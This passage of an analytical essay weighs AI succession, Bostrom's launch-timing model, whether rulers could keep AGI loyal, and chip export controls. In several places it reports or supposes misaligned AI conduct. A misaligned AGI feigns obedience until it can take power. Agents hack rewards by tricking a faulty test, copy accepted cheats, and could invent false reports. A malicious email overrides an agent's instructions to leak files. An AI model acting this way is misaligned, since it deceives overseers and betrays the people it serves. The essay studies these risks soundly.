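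The middle view has its own difficulty. A woman might cure her ageing, then improve her memory, then copy her mind onto a computer and edit it a thousand times over five centuries. By the end, she may have no more in common with her first self than a worthy successor would. If that outcome is acceptable for her but terrible when a company builds it from scratch, the difference must be in how it came about, since she consented to each change and could have stopped at any point. In an interview with Faggella, *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, Carlsmith applies similar reasoning to humanity as a whole. As the title suggests, he would leave the future to a civilisation that had grown wiser with AI's help rather than to a single machine.

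### The case for keeping humans in charge

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues for human rule in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He says companies should not build AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, because people could not keep control of it and it would replace them instead of helping them. He wants developers to build powerful tools instead. This would also answer Sutton's charge of slavery, since nobody can enslave a tool that has no interests. But no one has a reliable test for whether a sophisticated system has interests, so a society that meant to build only tools might enslave some systems without knowing it.

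Some defenders of human rule appeal to legitimacy. Kulveit says that most people want their children to inherit the future, and that successionists could probably get their way only by force or trickery. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, says in his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* that some people would like to do away with human beings and leave the planet to intelligent machines. He disagrees, and says "we could take a vote on that". The vote would almost certainly go his way. It would show that no laboratory has permission to decide the matter for everyone else, though it would not show what a better world contains. Stewart (2025), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, goes further, arguing on biological grounds that AI would have no rightful claim to lead even if it could do everything better than we can.

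Samuel objects that value is "always value to someone", so successionists can't rank species as if from outside the universe. Humans matter, she writes, because "we're valuable to us". She does not want humanity to stay as it is, however. Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* describes a duty "to remain profoundly human", and Samuel characterizes this kind of response as accepting technology that cures disease but refusing technology that enhances the species. She finds that insufficient, because farming reshaped our jaws and algorithms are now reshaping our attention. She wants a new humanism for deciding which changes to accept.

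Samuel's account of value is a good reply to anyone who would sacrifice people to increase the total intelligence or complexity in the universe, since nobody benefits from complexity as such. It is less effective against Faggella's argument from consciousness, because a conscious AI would also be someone, and its life would have value to it. Any group could say "we're valuable to us" and then ignore everyone else. Samuel's premise gives humans a strong reason not to accept their own extinction, but it doesn't settle how they should treat other minds.

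Kulveit offers an explanation of why successionism, the belief that AI is our rightful heir, spreads regardless of whether it is true. Most people who build advanced AI know the argument that it could end human control, but they also want to think of themselves as good and to be on the winning side of history. They may also feel sad at the prospect of becoming obsolete. These thoughts are painful to hold together. Successionism relieves the pain by letting builders see themselves as heroes and the loss as progress. Kulveit expects this pressure to be strongest among people who work closest to AGI.

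Samuel's reporting fits this account. After the symposium, a researcher from a major AI company told her he would accept human extinction, because AIs have learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. She also met people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI there. But guests at an invitation-only event about replacing humanity are not a fair sample of their profession. Kulveit also describes successionism as a less common way of relieving the tension than, for example, believing that it is better for the good guys to build AGI first.

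An explanation of why people hold a belief is also no evidence against it. Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he says this part of his essay is not about whether it is true. The same method could also explain the belief that humans should stay in charge, since humans have an obvious motive for believing it. A slave owner in 1800 had a similar motive for his beliefs about slaves.

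### A step that nobody could take back

The most serious objection to succession is that the successor might not be conscious. It could talk about joy, write music and settle the galaxy without having a single experience, and nobody would be left to notice the mistake. If consciousness is what matters, the universe would be worthless. Kulveit argues that we understand consciousness, meaning and value too poorly to take this risk, and that the loss might be irreversible.

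Even if a good successor is possible, the one we get might not be good. Kulveit accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then acting as if they had shown that whatever AI companies build will be good. We also couldn't rely on an AI's own testimony about whether it would be a good successor. Some chatbots have already persuaded their users to campaign for AI rights, which Kulveit takes as a sign that machines can become more persuasive without any progress in moral philosophy.

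Successionists can make their support conditional, as the astrophysicist Martin Rees does in an interview for Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory. The interview's title gives his view as "If they're conscious, we should step aside". Successionists can also reply that permanent human rule is a gamble too. If AIs are conscious and humans keep them as servants forever, or prevent the best of them from existing, that is also an enormous loss, and people would have chosen it in the same state of ignorance. This is the best reply available because it doesn't depend on confidence about machine consciousness, but it supports waiting more than handing over.

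Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a successor civilisation would be worth a hundred times as much as a human one if it were conscious, and nothing if it were not. With a 10% chance of consciousness, its expected value is ten times that of human rule, so a successionist might want to take the chance. But suppose that a thousand years of research would raise the chance to 50%. If the future lasts a billion years, the wait uses up a millionth of it and makes the expected value about five times as high. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2003, that even very long delays in technology could be worthwhile if they made existential catastrophe less likely. So people who care most about the far future have the strongest reason to be patient, unless they fear that civilisation will collapse in the meantime or that the delay will never end. People alive today, however, would not benefit from a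 thousand-year wait.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only what would be best for people who already exist. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view, and it leaves out people whose birth depends on what we do. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and stop ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

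In his simplest version, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, their risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which would give them an average of about 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. When the chance of disaster is x, launching superintelligence gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%. The threshold is so high because the possible gain in years is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

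A choice between now and never is unrealistic, so Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. In one row of his results, he assumes this work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The delays below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column follows from the same assumptions.

| Risk of disaster if launched now | Best delay | Risk at launch |
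|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 1% |
| 5% | none | 5% |
| 20% | 8.1 months | 19% |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 19% |

The best delay is (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)] years, where p is the current risk of disaster and r is the rate at which it falls (about 0.105 for a 10% annual improvement). The yearly risk of dying is m₀ before the launch (1/40, or 0.025) and m₁ after it (1/1,400, or about 0.0007). For a starting risk of 50%, the bracketed expression is 0.5 × 0.130/0.0243, or about 2.68. Its logarithm is 0.987, and dividing by 0.105 gives 9.4 years.

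On these assumptions, whatever the starting risk, the best time to launch is when the risk that everyone dies has fallen to about 19%. At that point, the gain from another year of safety work equals the loss from waiting. The work would raise each person's chance of surviving the launch by about two percentage points. But each person would also have a 2.5% chance of dying of something else during that year, and the launch they missed would have had about a four in five chance of going well.

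That figure depends heavily on the assumed death rate. Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. In his model, 2.5% of people die each year from the start, because he treats an average of 40 remaining years of life as a constant annual risk of death. In reality, most deaths come late in life. With a death rate of 0.8%, people would wait under the same formula until the risk was about 6%. The right figure would be somewhat higher after a long delay, since the people now alive would be older by then.

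In Bostrom's model, if people care 3% less about each successive year, the best delay at a starting risk of 20% rises from eight months to 2.6 years. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI first exists, when researchers can study the real system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years.

The model leaves out nearly everything that both sides of the succession dispute care about. It gives no weight to human rule or future generations, or to digital minds, which Bostrom puts aside with other "arcane" matters. Bostrom remarks that people could tolerate an even higher chance of misaligned superintelligence than of extinction, plausibly as high as 100%, because a misaligned AI might not kill everyone. Under the simple model, it would be a complete success if an AI took all power from humans and let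 them live for 1,400 years in good health.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds Bostrom's paper alarming. Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future, and Häggström is dismayed to see him consider only people alive now. Häggström calls Bostrom's statement of this limit "a kind of deniability clause", since it lets Bostrom say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. This is partly unfair, because Bostrom says at the outset what he is leaving out and at the end that his analysis supports no particular policy. But some readers will remember only the abstract's statement that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting".

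Häggström also objects that the model measures how long and how well people live, but people want other things too. He cares about future generations, so a calculation that ignores this doesn't reflect his interests, even though it claims to serve them. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in return for living to 1,000. He also notes that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence, though he doesn't insist on unanimity because that would amount to a ban.

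Bostrom's argument in the paper complicates the question of consent because the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. If a majority of healthy people votes to wait twenty years, it is also deciding that many people who are ill today will die without the treatment they hoped for. But a failed launch would kill those who voted against it as well as those who voted for it, whereas a patient who chooses dangerous surgery usually risks only their own life.

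### Delay, a permanent ban and human change

Delaying superintelligence is compatible with most of the moral views in the dispute, though people on both sides often argue as if the only choice were between building it soon and never building it. Kulveit is hostile to successionism but allows that a wiser humanity might one day choose to hand over. Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also seem to want superintelligence eventually, even though their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban with no time limit.

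A delay can become a permanent ban without anyone deciding on one. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. It could happen even if people were perfectly consistent. If the officials in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, waiting a few more decades will always be in their interest, and by then other healthy, middle-aged officials will have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would normally prevent this, so the danger is greatest under a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion, such as the elected world government.

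For that reason, he is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government-imposed pause could last longer, and if it exempted national security work, it could move AI into the military and make a coup easier. A strict worldwide prohibition might avoid that problem, but it is the most likely to become permanent, and the institutions that enforce it could lead to global totalitarianism. All of this assumes that someone could enforce a ban.

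Human nature could still change under a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. The government enforcing the ban could allow its citizens to cure ageing, improve their children's intelligence or move their minds onto computers. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest creating genetically engineered geniuses to guide the world through the transition, and Kulveit thinks people could become much wiser than they are now, individually and together. OpenAI's proposal to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people would let the limit rise as people improved. After a few centuries, the government might consist of minds more capable than any its founders had banned, and its citizens would have to decide whether humans were still in charge.

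## Could rulers keep control of the AI that serves them?

For humans to keep power through AI, the AI has to stay loyal, whether they rule other people or more capable minds. A dictator's AGI could fail in the same ways as an elected world government's, and the dictator would have fewer people around him who might notice.

### One regime, three outcomes

Suppose the government in the opening case has had an AGI in command of its police and army for thirty years. Its leaders now decide that the doctrine's ban on one religion was wrong and order the AGI to release the believers it has imprisoned.

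An AGI that obeys living rulers would let them change course. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in their essay for Forethought, allow for an institution whose values can change only through certain people's decisions. A few humans would then rule everyone else, and the arrangement would be only as stable as those few, who may quarrel or change their minds. The AGI would also obey a rival who seized the presidency or a hacker who successfully impersonated the president.

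If an AGI enforced a founding doctrine that nobody alive could amend, a human ideology would govern without human rulers. The AGI would refuse any order that violated the doctrine, and might arrest the leaders who gave it. A usurper would therefore gain little from taking over the government. But nobody could correct the founders' mistakes, even those the founders came to regret.

A founder might compromise by telling the AGI always to do what he and his colleagues would have wanted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this is one of the goals an institution could preserve. The AGI could ask the founders while they were alive, but after their deaths it would have to work out their answers itself, so a regime that began by obeying its rulers would end up enforcing a doctrine.

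A misaligned AGI's response to the order would prove very little. It might open the prisons because it still needs the leaders' trust, then stop obeying once it could run the power stations and chip factories without their help. That would end human hegemony in both senses. The regime's surveillance and its ban on rival AI would still work, but would now protect the AI's goals from people.

These three regimes could look identical for decades. The leaders would discover that they were serving a doctrine only when they tried to change it, and they might not discover that an AGI was misaligned until it was too late to do anything about it.

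### Would a coup make an AI takeover easier?

The soldiers, officials and engineers whom a plotter could replace with AI are also the people who might notice the AI misbehaving. The plotter can't ask a thousand engineers to check his systems for hidden goals, because most of them would oppose the coup. He has to let the AI break into networks or command drones when he is least able to supervise it, which gives the AI an excellent opportunity to pursue any goals it has of its own.

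This matters because there is an expected-value argument for tolerating a coup. Suppose a human dictatorship would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. If a dictator would reliably prevent an AI takeover by ending the race between developers, a coup would be an improvement whenever the risk of AI takeover without one exceeded 10%.

But a coup may not prevent an AI takeover in the cases where one was likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the most advanced AI has a 30% chance of being misaligned, and that a misaligned AI would have a 30% chance of taking over while its developer's staff are watching it, but a 90% chance if a plotter puts it in command. The coup then raises the overall risk of AI takeover from 9% to 27%. When the plotter does end up in power, the AI is nearly always loyal, and so would not have taken over even without the coup.

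One good reply is that the dictator might use his power to slow down. With his domestic rivals gone, he could spend decades making the next system safer. This works only if his country is far ahead of the others. In a close international race, he would face the same pressure to hurry as before, with fewer critics.

The other reply is that a successful coup is weak evidence that the AI is loyal. A misaligned AI might keep a human president in place for years because he is useful, for example in dealing with foreign governments, and then remove him. Whether that would count as a human or an AI takeover is debatable. On this view a coup looks even more dangerous, because the dictator could still lose power to the AI after winning.

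The argument is strongest for small, secret plots. A popular president who took control of AI gradually could have thousands of loyal experts inspect it, and so would have less need to trust it blindly.

### What the ants could ask for

Even if the AI stays loyal, it is unclear what it would mean for a far more capable mind to serve a narrow creed. A person can't give examples of options that no person could think of, so the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses an analogy in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He writes seven short fictional memoirs by humans who serve ants. He assumes that the ants have somehow made the humans loyal and asks whether the ants would get what they wanted.

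At first the humans do only what ants understand. They build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters, but never study disease, so the colonies die when an epidemic comes. In the next memoir the humans have more freedom and find killing anteaters deeply satisfying. They breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to the colonies to spear them. The ants could not have forbidden this, because they have no concept of an anteater farm.

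Stricter rules prevent the farms but make the humans much less useful. If the humans are only allowed to give the ants information, they can't explain a deadly fungus to them. Humans who are only allowed to act in ways that ants would recognise can lead an infected ant away from the colony, but they can't use an antifungal drug.

In the sixth memoir, the anthill is a "sacred concept" that nobody may alter, while everything else can change. The humans fill other planets with laboratories working to protect the anthills on Earth from new diseases, meteorites and the ageing sun. The ants stay where they are and never learn what a planet is. A ruling party that made its own supremacy a sacred concept could end up like the ants. Its congress might meet every five years for a billion years while the AGI protecting it made all the important decisions.

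The last memoir describes a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It has some ants accelerated to near the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop quickly, though its members disagree about whether ants would want this. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, since ants that could understand the choice would be very different from real ants. If the council gave up and did what it thought was good for ants, it would be acting on its own values. An AGI that tried to do what its dead founders would have wanted would be in the same position. Even a faithful AGI could therefore move from enforcing the founders' doctrine to ruling by its own judgement without ever deciding to disobey.

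Some regimes would have less trouble than the ants. A dictator who only wants his statues to stand forever might be happy with the sixth memoir. Conitzer allows that people might settle for some of these arrangements, though they would miss most of what the universe could offer. None of them would satisfy a ruler who wants to keep making real decisions.

The gap between humans and AI may also be much smaller than that between ants and humans. Conitzer considers whether AI might be only somewhat better than the best experts, who could then follow its reasoning with effort, but he doubts it. A regime could try to keep the gap small by using only human-level AGI, but this would work only as long as its ban on stronger systems held.

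Conitzer suggests that aligning a superintelligence really well might require solving every problem in philosophy. One of these problems is whether moral facts exist. If they do, a superintelligence might discover them, which could reassure most people but would alarm a government whose doctrine contradicted them. A regime that had banned philosophy to keep its doctrine stable would be badly prepared for either possibility.

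### Rulers whom nobody needs

Rulers could also lose control without a coup or a disloyal AI. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment, and their argument applies to autocrats as well as voters. The autocratic governments of South Korea and Taiwan needed to invest in education and the rule of law, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped bring about democracy two generations later. A state that ran on AI would not need to make those investments.

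Each step towards that state would look sensible. AI officials could work around the clock, and if they stayed under control, they would not take bribes or build their own power bases. Countries that kept human officials might fall behind those that replaced them. A president might begin by asking an AI for advice about a budget. Later, the AI might draft the budget law, a second AI might explain how it fits with existing law, and auditors might use a third to check the result. The president could still refuse to sign, but he would have no independent way to know what would happen if he refused. Kulveit and colleagues describe high-level decisions that are "disconnected from citizens and even politicians".

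Every AI in this government might be doing its assigned job. One raises revenue and another strengthens the army, but none is assigned to make sure the president's judgement still matters. Testing each system for loyalty would therefore miss the problem. In the most extreme version, the state comes to treat human decisions as a source of delay or a security risk and removes people from decision-making, including those nominally in charge.

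Obvious remedies may only move the problem. If the government taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost their job, people will be able to live, but they will depend on a state that no longer needs them. Ideologies could also stop depending on people. A creed that ruins its followers has usually died out, because only people could keep it going. If AI systems kept a creed going, it could outlast any harm it did to people.

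A ruler with a truly loyal AGI could ask it whether he is losing influence and order it to put him back in charge. But each time he insisted on deciding something himself, the decision would probably be slower and worse, and in a crisis he might choose to let the AI handle it. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure to erode rules that protect human influence, because the more value is lost by following such rules, the stronger the incentive to evade them.

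Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends heavily on competition. A world government without rivals could tolerate slow human decisions, so gradual disempowerment is a greater danger for rulers still struggling for supremacy than for those who have secured it. The argument also rests on reasoning about incentives, with little measurement so far. The researchers propose tracking indicators such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, but they don't report figures for it.

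### Can developers train an ideology into AI?

Nobody can test the loyalty of an AGI yet, but researchers have tested how firmly today's language models hold a political line. China's rules for public AI services make Chinese models an obvious test case. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all six Chinese models it tested on Taiwan's sovereignty failed. MiniMax M2 scored 5 out of 10 in Chinese and 6 in English, while Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored zero in both languages. R1 even repeated the government's position in its private reasoning before answering. It followed the official line more closely than DeepSeek's earlier, less advanced chat model, which had scored 5 in Chinese.

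The official line has also become harder to notice. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) followed one family of models through three generations. The share of sensitive questions that the models refused fell from 25% to zero, while their answers moved towards the official narrative. An AI judge scored the answers, so the scores are a rough guide. An inspector who counted only refusals would have concluded that censorship had ended. Frank also found evidence that models still contain the facts they leave out of their answers.

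Other findings suggest the line is fragile. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models on 100 questions about topics sensitive in China. DeepSeek R1's answers differed markedly from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but the answers from a copy on Amazon's cloud did not. A regime could run its AGI on its own servers, but it would have to control every copy.

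It takes little training data to give a model a new ideology. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions, written from either a left-wing or a right-wing position. The answers were factually defensible and named no parties or politicians. The model's opinions then moved in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. Training on 50 answers about workplace policy moved it about 90% as far to the left as the left-wing economics answers did.

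This would help a government that wanted to install a doctrine, but the developers did not control how far the ideology spread. Some of the trained models defended political violence or racist pseudoscience, neither of which appeared in the training answers. Even training on economics answers meant to be balanced moved the model to the right. A ministry that trained an AGI on its economic policy might therefore also give it opinions about religion or the use of force that no minister had chosen.

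Graham and colleagues then diluted the political answers with an equal amount of ordinary training data. The left-wing model kept about half of its shift, which was still detectable in all ten political areas they tested. The right-wing model, trained by the same method, kept a detectable shift in only two.

Later training can also reverse a model's slant. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), a small Chinese model, Qwen3-8B, was more receptive to left-wing users than to right-wing ones. Training it on political articles from the online encyclopedia Grokipedia reversed this, but training it on matching Wikipedia articles did not.

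Training a model to be neutral may only hide its earlier leanings. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Tam used tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic language, then measured 84 prompts along it. The scores spanned a range of 1.75 before the training and 0.40 afterwards, and the answers became balanced. But the partisan structure remained, and Tam warns that a user's political identity could bring partisan answers back. If doctrinal training works the same way, an AGI could recite the doctrine perfectly while keeping whatever it had learned before.

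### When instructions conflict

A ruler would want the AGI to put his orders above everyone else's. Language models usually receive standing instructions from their operator, called a system prompt, followed by messages from the user. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) used the system prompt to tell models to take left-wing or right-wing positions, then asked them 200 yes-or-no political questions. Most models' answers hardly changed, but those of OpenAI's small GPT-5 models did. Including four political questions with sample answers in the user's message had more effect, especially on newer and larger models.

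An operator and a user can conflict over something as simple as output format. When they ask for different formats, Llama 3.1 8B follows the user by default, according to *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026). The same paper describes an attack in which a malicious email overrode an AI system's standing instructions and made it send out confidential files, without anyone clicking on anything. An AGI that ran a police force would have to read messages from suspects, some of whom would try the same attack.

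A change of wording can alter an AI's position even when no one intends to manipulate it. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), replacing one politically loaded term with its rival made openly available models switch sides in 16.9% of comparisons, and made three closed commercial models do so in 4.2%. A police AGI that switched sides at even the lower rate, about one case in 24, would not be enforcing a fixed doctrine.

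More capable models won't necessarily hold their positions more firmly. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) gave seven models about 200,000 invented personas and found that the larger models' political positions shifted more widely and became more polarised. Loyalty may also be hard to test in advance. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models showed structured priorities when values conflicted, but these depended on how researchers elicited them. An AGI that passed a written test on the doctrine might act differently when given real tools.

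Most of these experiments used small or older models and measured what they said, which is limited evidence of what an AGI would do with an army. A determined government could also train its system far more thoroughly than these researchers did. Still, the results better fit an AI that adopts the views of whoever last trained or prompted it than one that defends its founder's creed against anyone who tries to change it. Such a pliable AI would suit living rulers, as long as nobody else could retrain or prompt it.

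### How cheating spreads between agents

A regime would need millions of AI agents working together, and agents that behave well alone may behave badly in a group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of which ran on one OpenAI model. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass them all. The agents could submit honest work that failed, report the faulty test, or break an explicit rule by writing code to trick the test.

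Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 33% cheated in the first round of working in teams, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. In later rounds, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

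Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats copied them. In networks of 256 agents with a single planted cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

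This looks more like conformity than rebellion, since many agents said the system seemed to allow the cheat. Conformity could still ruin a regime by leading its rulers to act on false reports. If an automated ministry judged its police agents by how many conspiracies they uncovered, one agent that invented conspiracies could teach the rest to do the same. Vaid tested only programming tasks and planted the first cheat in most experiments, so it is uncertain how often this would happen elsewhere.

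Something similar has happened when no one planted a cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes mathematical agents that shared a library of accepted proofs, where fraudulent proofs spread as agents looked for good techniques to borrow. Misbehaviour also seems to have spread among the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports no evidence so far that any of them tried to report or stop it.

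Vaid's results give some support to regularly resetting agents, one of the proposed defences against value drift. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure fell to 39%. But resetting an agent doesn't change the files it reads. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes goals and ideologies that spread between agents through ordinary messages and survive resets because the agents also write them into files. They can change what a whole system is working towards, although agents explicitly warned about them resisted them.

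Models also differ widely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and in all 84 cases where it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test. A ruler might want agents like that to run his police, because they would be hard to corrupt. But an agent that follows a rule while the rest of its team breaks it might also follow the constitution against the ruler's orders.

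## Could control of chips and data centres stop stronger AI?

The defences against value drift in Forethought's essay depend on one AI checking another. A new system much more capable than its examiner may be able to hide a flaw or persuade the examiner to drop an objection. So a government that trusts its present AGI has a reason to forbid any AI its examiners could not understand, both in its own laboratories and in a rival's.

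Such a ban could serve human hegemony over other people or over more capable minds. In both cases, compute is the obvious thing to control, because training a leading model takes a building full of specialised chips, which is hard to hide.

### Why rulers might forbid stronger AI, and why they might not

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a cautious regime could keep its AGIs away from any question on which their judgements diverged and settle it by a crude rule instead. Their most extreme regime, which stops all progress in philosophy and technology, would leave its AGIs with little to learn. A ban on more capable AI would be less extreme, because the government could still use its existing AGI to improve vaccines and railways.

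Rivals are the main reason not to ban stronger AI. If a neighbouring state builds one anyway, the state with the ban loses. A world government would have no rivals to worry about, but a ban would still cost it a great deal of wealth, and its ageing ministers might die of diseases that a stronger AI could have cured. The sums tempting people today are already large. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic has been boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

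To last, a regime that bans stronger AI would also have to outlive the Earth, which the Sun's expansion will make uninhabitable in a few billion years. It could keep the ban for a million years and use less than a thousandth of that time, and it may not need superintelligence to settle other planets, since human-level AGIs could work on the rockets slowly. The danger is greater for a regime that halts all technology early and builds AGIs to enforce the halt against everyone, including its own later leaders, because nobody would have the authority to start work when the time came to leave.

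### Who has the chips

Advanced AI chips depend on very few companies. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the leading ones, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. A government that controlled any one of these firms could slow everyone else's AI development.

The data centres are easy to find too. Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, has a campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia that is among the biggest in the country. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite photographs to identify the cooling units on the roofs. They estimated how much heat these units could remove, and from that how much electricity the computers inside could use. One zone of the campus had so few cooling towers that they ruled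 out powerful AI chips there. Elsewhere, vapour above a tower and coloured "ghosts" around moving fans suggested that the machines were running.

Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out that Horinger probably contained about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has roughly three-quarters of the computing power of an Nvidia H100, the usual unit of comparison. Together, the chips provide about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still far less than Colossus 2 has now.

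A shortage of chips, rather than of electricity, holds China back. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China, compared with 56 in the United States. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's total output of computing power at about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, and American export controls on chipmaking equipment limit how quickly it can improve. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-speed memory in 2028 as China could supply at home, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's, according to a separate Epoch AI analysis.

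Chinese companies have been getting round the shortage by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report relaying figures from the *South China Morning Post*, puts this remote access at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If that is right, Chinese firms can rent about twelve times as much computing power abroad as Huawei has at Horinger.

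The United States moved to close this route on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls says its new rule is meant to stop companies evading the existing limits by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, less than a thousandth of Colossus 2.

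The rule blocks some obvious ways around it. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by dividing a customer's chips between ten linked sites. Owners who bought chips for a permitted purpose need a new licence if they later turn them over to a Chinese customer. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on, but it exempts qualifying American companies.

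But the same rule formally repealed most of a January 2025 framework, including its export category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A government that controls chips but not weights restricts the means of training models but not the export of trained ones.

All of these measures control who builds stronger AI rather than whether it gets built. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, mostly at American sites. The American government wants its rivals to have less compute and its own companies to have more. If the policy worked perfectly, it might help one country dominate the others, which is human hegemony in the first sense, but it would not stop American companies from creating more capable minds.

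### What an owner can watch, refuse or switch off

Whoever owns a data centre has some power over the AI inside it. Epoch AI's list of record-holding sites names SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user, so Anthropic rents from a competitor. An owner knows how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much electricity the chips use. It can also turn a customer away, end a contract or cut the power.

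A cloud provider may not know what its chips are calculating. A customer can encrypt its data, or split one project among several providers so that each sees only an ordinary amount of work. Governments know even less. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government needs something like banks' "know your customer" checks to know how China is using compute, and even to enforce its existing rules.

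Companies that own their chips don't depend on a cloud provider that could cut them off. To stop them, a state has to send inspectors or have put some control in place before the chips were sold. Toby Ord mentions one such control, a chip that reports its location and stops working if someone blocks the signal. The government in the opening case could go much further and have its AGI read every job in every data centre it controlled, but it still couldn't see what was running in data centres abroad.

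Trained models are harder to control than the chips that produced them. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, retrain it and pass it on. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the leading closed models. Everlyn and colleagues name GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as the latest in a run of striking releases. Michael Parekh's newsletter, *AI: Reset to Zero*, reports Amodei's view that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A ban imposed today could therefore stop people training the next generation of models, but it could not recall models already published. A regime that wanted to cap ability at some level would have to act before anyone published a model at that level, which would give it only months after the leading closed models got there.

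Copies of a model are of limited use without chips, though. A person who downloads one can run one assistant, or a handful, but running millions of AI workers still requires data centres.

### How a fixed limit wears away

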